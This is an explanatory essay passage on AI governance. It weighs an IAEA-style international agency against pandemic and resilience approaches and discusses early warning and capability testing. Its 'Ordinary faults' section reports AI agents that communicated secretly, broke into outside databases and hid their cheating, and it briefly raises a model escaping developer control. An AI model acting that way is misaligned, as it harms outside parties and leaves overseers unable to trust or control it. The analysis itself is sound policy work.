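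Critics usually raise three objections, and Belfield replies to each.

#### No agreement on the risk

Critics say governments agreed about the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957 but do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield answers that the main governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing each new model will produce evidence on the disputed points. Testers have since produced plenty of evidence, but they can disagree about the same model, as they did over GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in biology.

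Agreement about the danger may not be enough to get countries to accept shared controls. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

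Belfield's proposal could meet the same resistance. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain, so China could easily see an agency that rations chips as a way to preserve their lead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a proposal for the United States and China to start negotiating at once and set up an initial agency by 2028. The IAEA was founded 12 years after Hiroshima, and the treaty that gave its inspections their present importance came 11 years after that.

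#### Software is intangible

Belfield argues that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy, even though the finished model is only a file. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's and draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could monitor such a run much as they monitor uranium centrifuges.

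This reply works well for the newest models but badly for older abilities that are still dangerous, because those abilities keep getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

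Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms, or in training a model across many sites, would make his proposal much less attractive. Such improvements in algorithms were arguably already under way when he wrote.

Chips are also harder to control than uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with a radiation detector. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips into China and predicts that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up.

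#### The IAEA failed

Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA, and the agency has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Belfield says that most assessments still consider the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for violations, and that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes this mainly to the large majority of governments that decided a bomb was not worth building. Nobody knows how many of them would have decided differently without inspections, so the small number of nuclear states doesn't prove that inspections work.

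It may be fairer to say that the IAEA is good at letting a government that doesn't want a bomb prove that it isn't building one. That approach fits AI poorly, because AI companies do want to build frontier models and Belfield's agency would not ask them to stop. The agency would have to judge whether each model was safe enough, which is much harder than determining whether a country has a bomb. AI Frontiers similarly argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

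Supporters of an international agency would spend money on inspectors, chip records and shared tests. AI Frontiers objects that this would take effort away from more practical work, such as technical standards like those for civil aviation. The objection is stronger for diplomats' time than for money, because national regulators could use the chip records and tests even without the agency.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

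Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that much of this research does not need the two technologies to be very similar, although critics of the comparison usually list their differences. It uses nuclear history as a source of concepts for discussing deterrence and arms races, as a record of mistakes, and as proof that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before.

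One study in the review warns AI developers not to postpone safety work in the hope of a secure lead over their rivals, because Soviet spies got information out of Los Alamos despite the Manhattan Project's security. The same history suggests that when testers find a severe capability in one company's model, governments should expect other developers to have it soon.

Researchers disagree about verification. Many doubt that inspectors could ever check AI software as reliably as they check nuclear material. One paper argues that the difficulties could become no greater than those nuclear inspectors have handled, provided that governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Researchers who study domestic safety rules are more optimistic, perhaps because regulators of nuclear power and aviation already deal with private companies and learn from accident reports.

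The review probably makes the comparison look somewhat more useful than it is. Hatz included only studies that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so the review would leave out a researcher who considered the comparison and dropped it. The nuclear age has also happened only once, which makes it hard to tell which policies mattered.

Klyman and Piliero oppose copying nuclear controls for AI, but they see a useful model in an American-Soviet agreement that required each side to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres at sea. They suggest that governments give similar notice of dangerous AI incidents and the start of large training runs. This would need little more than a few officials and a secure line between capitals, so it is among the cheapest proposals in the debate.

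### Are pandemics a closer match?

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences but spreads much faster. In that respect it is more like a virus, which can also start in many places and multiply easily. The first person to notice a problem with either is likely to be a private individual or an employee, such as a doctor or a software engineer. A warning from elsewhere can also give people time to respond before a virus crosses a border or downloadable models catch up with closed ones.

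Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, applies lessons from pandemic planning to AI. The order required agencies to test models but didn't specify what to do if a test revealed a serious threat, so the article predicted a rushed response. The government's response to Fable 5 in June 2026 was rushed, as predicted. The article uses as its model a White House office, created after COVID-19, that advises the president on pandemics, clarifies agencies' roles, and runs drills. A government that followed this advice would spend less on any single sensor and more on staff who check reports and practise the response.

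The article also lists differences. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand frontier models. Dangerous biological research is confined to approved facilities. All pandemic threats involve a biological agent, whereas AI threats range from terrorism to loss of control.

A more basic limit is that an outbreak leaves victims to count, while a capability can exist unused. Suppose that a health system has a 5% chance of noticing each case of a new disease, independently of the others. The chance that it has noticed nothing after $n$ cases is

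$$P(\text{missed}) = 0.95^n$$

The chance of missing an outbreak is about 60% after ten cases and 0.6% after 100. Real systems can do far worse, because the reasons for missing one case often apply to the next, as they did in Ituri. Even there, the deaths eventually revealed the outbreak. For an AI capability that nobody has used, the number of cases, $n$, is zero, and the chance of missing it stays at 100% until somebody tests for it. Counting incidents works for disease, but it cannot replace capability evaluations for AI.

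An epidemic can end as people become immune or health workers break the chains of infection, but copies of a downloaded model remain usable for as long as somebody keeps them.

### Putting resilience first

Some researchers accept that AI is dangerous but think governments focus too much on the models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that its effects on society will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations can change than by what it can do. They want a broad mix of defences and consider resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected.

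However, the time organisations take to adapt to AI offers little protection against attackers, who can use a new model without reorganising a company first. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue for resilience because controls on access depend on a single barrier, and they expect rivals to match the leading models within months. One cheaper training method could break that barrier and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared. Better software repair, or screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would help wherever the attack came from.

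Their best example is software that automatically searches for security flaws. Such programs have long outperformed people at some of this work, and anyone can download them, yet they have become standard tools for defenders. The authors admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that at one point teenagers could knock major websites offline. Biology looks less promising, because defences such as vaccines take much longer to build.

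Kapoor and Narayanan still list early warning systems among the things governments should build, along with ways to get information quickly to those who need to strengthen their defences. They would direct warnings mainly to hospitals, power companies and DNA suppliers, rather than to an official deciding whether to block a model. They think governments underinvest in this because it requires laws, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a company.

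Toner calls the time between the first appearance of an ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". For cyberattacks, the gap between closed and downloadable models suggests a buffer of six or seven months. If hospitals need a year to replace their vulnerable systems, a warning when testers first find the ability comes five or six months too late. Governments could make up the difference by forecasting the ability earlier or by delaying its spread, and Toner supports some of both. Each month of earlier warning adds a month for repairs, if somebody pays for them, so governments can value better tests and forecasts fairly directly by the months they add.

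Toner does not extend her argument to loss of control. If a model could escape its developer's control, the first copy might already be dangerous, leaving no buffer. In that case, spending on tests and monitoring inside companies would be much harder to replace.

Kapoor and colleagues also want early warning of AI that can automate AI research. They argue that most tests use tasks with easily checked answers, where models have improved fastest, so they also give models long, open-ended research projects. In the first trials, AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. The researchers plan to repeat the trials as models improve, which is essential because a single result will soon be out of date.

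A country's resilience to AI harm has to be measured separately from what models can do. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) argues that tests before release are a weak guide to harm, because harm also depends on how widely people use a model and what they connect it to. It proposes assessing how vulnerable and resilient a whole country is. A government might find, for example, that it knows far more about what the latest model can do than about how many of its hospitals could keep working without computers.

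### Ordinary faults

Other writers think that talk of catastrophe distracts from ordinary mistakes. Afina and Lewis (2023) made an early version of this complaint in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, where they said that comparisons with nuclear weapons were distorting the debate about regulation.

Breakthrough Journal extends its argument against the nuclear comparison to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents communicated secretly, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The journal attributes this to training that had rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI had also given the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. On this account, the agents were repeating what had worked in training, not acting on a will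 of their own.

The explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring. A 46-cent chip caused the false missile warnings of June 1980, and having such an ordinary cause did not make them any less dangerous. Training that rewards undetected cheating could also produce models that are better at hiding it. Breakthrough Journal accepts that AI could contribute to catastrophes through human misuse, and objects mainly to the focus on human extinction and on machines with their own motives.

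In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, Karpf distinguishes between the harm a technology does when it works as advertised on a large scale and the harm it does when it works badly. The distinction is still useful, although his 2023 claim that people greatly overestimated what AI models were useful for has aged poorly. Capability evaluations mainly test for the harm a model could do by working well. They might not reveal a badly secured test environment or a reward for cheating.

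Finding such faults takes detailed logs, outside checks of containment, and investigators who can examine near misses. These measures cost little compared with training a frontier model, and people don't have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe to adopt them.
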